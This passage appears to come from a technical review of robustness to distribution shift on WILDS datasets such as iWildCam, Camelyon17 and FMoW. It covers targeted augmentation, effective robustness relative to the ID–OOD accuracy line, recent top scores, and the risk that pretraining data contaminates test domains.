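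Targeted augmentation is guaranteed to do better only if domains differ from each other more than examples within a domain do, and few features are useful. For these numbers, the theorem's conditions hold for 240 to 311 training domains, although the simulations show large gains outside that range too. The theory also assumes that training and test domains come from the same population. This assumption fits iWildCam, whose cameras were assigned randomly, better than Camelyon17, whose test hospital was chosen for being distinctive.

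Tailored augmentation requires knowing which features mislead the model and being able to change them without changing the others. This is easy for stain colours. Pasting animals onto new backgrounds requires an outline of each animal, which the ordinary iWildCam labels do not include. It is less obvious what to alter in a satellite image of a village without changing how wealthy the village looks.

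Targeted augmentation also helps models that start from CLIP, but the gains are smaller. With ViT-L/14, it raised the OOD score from 43.5% to 45.5% on iWildCam and from 96.0% to 97.1% on Camelyon17.

*Connect Later* combines the two approaches. It pretrains on unlabelled images with generic augmentations, then fine-tunes on labelled images with targeted augmentations, which the designer can base on how the unlabelled target images look. Pretraining alone gave inconsistent results across datasets, and targeted fine-tuning made better use of the pretrained features. Pretraining seems to add a benefit beyond that of targeted augmentation, because self-training with pseudo-labels from a model that already used targeted augmentation did no better than the combined method.

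### Robustness or general accuracy

A method can raise the OOD score simply by making the classifier better overall. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found a strong positive correlation between ID and OOD performance on FMoW and iWildCam, across model architectures, hyperparameters, training set sizes and training durations. The correlation was weaker on Camelyon17.

Where there is such a line, researchers can subtract its prediction:

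effective robustness = OOD score − OOD score expected from the ID score

Three ERM models give a rough line for iWildCam. The 2021 baseline scored 47.0% ID and 31.0% OOD, and a large vision transformer on the leaderboard scored 55.8% and 41.4%, so each extra ID point goes with about 1.18 OOD points. A third network, PNASNet, lies close to the line, with 38.5% where it predicts 37.9%. The table applies this slope to the gains above:

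| Change | ID gain | OOD gain | OOD gain expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting animals (same species), without CLIP | 3.7 | 6.3 | 4.4 | +1.9 |
| Pasting animals (same species), CLIP ViT-L/14 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| WiSE-FT instead of fine-tuning, ViT-L/14 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 4.4 | +1.8 |
| LP-FT instead of fine-tuning, ViT-B/16 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 1.9 | −2.2 |
| FLYP instead of fine-tuning, ViT-B/16 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.8 | −4.2 |

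By this estimate, general accuracy accounts for about 70% of the benefit of WiSE-FT and of pasting animals without CLIP. FLYP mainly helps at familiar cameras. The slope is uncertain because the transformer's ID score has a reported uncertainty of 1.9 points, which would put WiSE-FT's difference anywhere between 0.6 and 2.6. Gao and colleagues used the line that Miller and colleagues had fitted to many models, and also found that pasting animals puts models above it, while generic augmentation moves them along it.

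A positive difference does not by itself show that a method performs well. Methods that try to remove all differences between domains also lay above the line, but most of them had lower OOD scores than training without augmentation. Zero-shot CLIP did slightly better on iWildCam's new cameras than on familiar ones, but it performed too poorly on both to be useful.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that choosing a model by its in-distribution (ID) score can mislead, because on some real datasets the models that do best under the shift do worse on ID data. Researchers who select models by ID score would miss this pattern because they discard the models that show it.

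In Koh and colleagues' Camelyon17 experiments, models chosen by ID validation did better at the training hospitals, but worse at the test hospital, than models chosen by OOD validation.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) offers one explanation. Wrong labels combined with many irrelevant features can reverse the correlation, because a model that fits the wrong labels has to use those features. iWildCam has wrong labels and plenty of irrelevant background, yet its correlation is strong, so these conditions do not always reverse it.

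The line is also less reliable when comparing different ways of fine-tuning the same model. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with two learning rates, and the resulting models differed in accuracy by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points under the shifts. ID scores are therefore reasonable for choosing a network for data like iWildCam, but poor for choosing fine-tuning settings such as the learning rate.

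*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers developers a check that requires no labels from the new domain. It compares how often pairs of models agree on familiar data with how often they agree on new data. Where models' accuracy on new data is linearly related to their accuracy on familiar data, their agreement follows a similar line.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The WILDS leaderboards are no longer maintained, so any list of top scores is provisional. These are some of the highest from recent papers and from the work above:

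| Dataset | ERM in 2021 | High later score | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam2020 | 31.0 | 48.6 | CLIP ViT-L/14, unlabelled photos from each test camera (L2C) |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 97.1 | CLIP ViT-L/14, stain variation |
| FMoW | 32.3 | 55.8 | CLIP, exact coordinates |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.57 | Exact coordinates, pretrained location component |
| CivilComments | 56.0 | About 72 | BERT or RoBERTa with group-robust training |

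The first three depend on CLIP, so they could not have entered the main leaderboard, which required each dataset's default network. Progress on CivilComments has been slow. Group DRO had already reached 70.0% in 2021.

Recent fine-tuning methods have added little by comparison. *StarFT* (2025), which uses a language model to describe features that CLIP should not rely on, reports better ID and OOD results on iWildCam and FMoW. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* reports the best OOD score on iWildCam among the methods it compares, but on FMoW its method only matches a simple penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values.

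*Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) raises the harmonic mean of ID and OOD macro F1 on iWildCam by 1.4%. This combined score does not separate gains at new cameras from gains at cameras seen in training. The paper also finds that longer fine-tuning can improve a model's fit to the training distribution while making it worse on shifted data.

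Published zero-shot scores on WILDS are mostly for CLIP (2021), so they are weak evidence of what the leading multimodal models of 2026 could do. More specialized models such as BioCLIP 2 do much better than CLIP on similar photos, at least when given a list of the species to expect. *WildIng* (2026) still treats new regions as a problem for such models. It adds text descriptions to the image features, on the grounds that a description of an animal changes less between regions than photos of it do.

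### What pretraining may already have seen

A model's pretraining set, drawn from much of the web, may include data from the same camera, hospital or reviewer as the test set, or even the test examples themselves, which anyone can download. This makes it less clear which domains are "unseen" than when networks started from random or ImageNet weights.

The worst form of contamination is training on test examples together with their labels. The risk is especially high for Amazon reviews, because the star rating normally appears beside the text. A model may also have seen the test images without labels, or other images from the same place. Either could help it in much the same way as the unlabelled data in WILDS 2.0 were meant to.

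CLIP probably did not memorize the labels. Its zero-shot macro F1 on iWildCam's test photos is only 11.0% to 15.5%, and on PatchCamelyon, a tumour task similar to Camelyon17, ViT-B/16 classifies 56.5% of patches correctly, little better than guessing. But unlabelled test images could still have improved CLIP's features, and these scores are not evidence about newer models, which have trained on far more data. Researchers could search for WILDS images in LAION, a public collection used to pretrain some versions of CLIP, but not in the unpublished data used to train OpenAI's version.

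These methods rely partly on the model having seen similar data before fine-tuning. Kumar and colleagues assume that the pretrained features suit both the training data and the new data, and suggest that this can happen when pretraining has covered inputs like both. The model has then seen inputs like those in the new domain, though not during fine-tuning. Effective robustness is ambiguous for the same reason, since a model can rise above the line either because it generalizes better or because it has already been trained on data from the test domain.

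Whether this makes a score misleading depends on the user. Satellite archives cover every country, so a model trained on unlabelled images of Malawi would have the same advantage when used there. But if a hospital has never shared its slides, the model can't have trained on them, and a score from a public test hospital could be too optimistic. The hospital would learn more by testing the model on a few hundred of its own labelled patches, provided they come from several patients and have never been put online.
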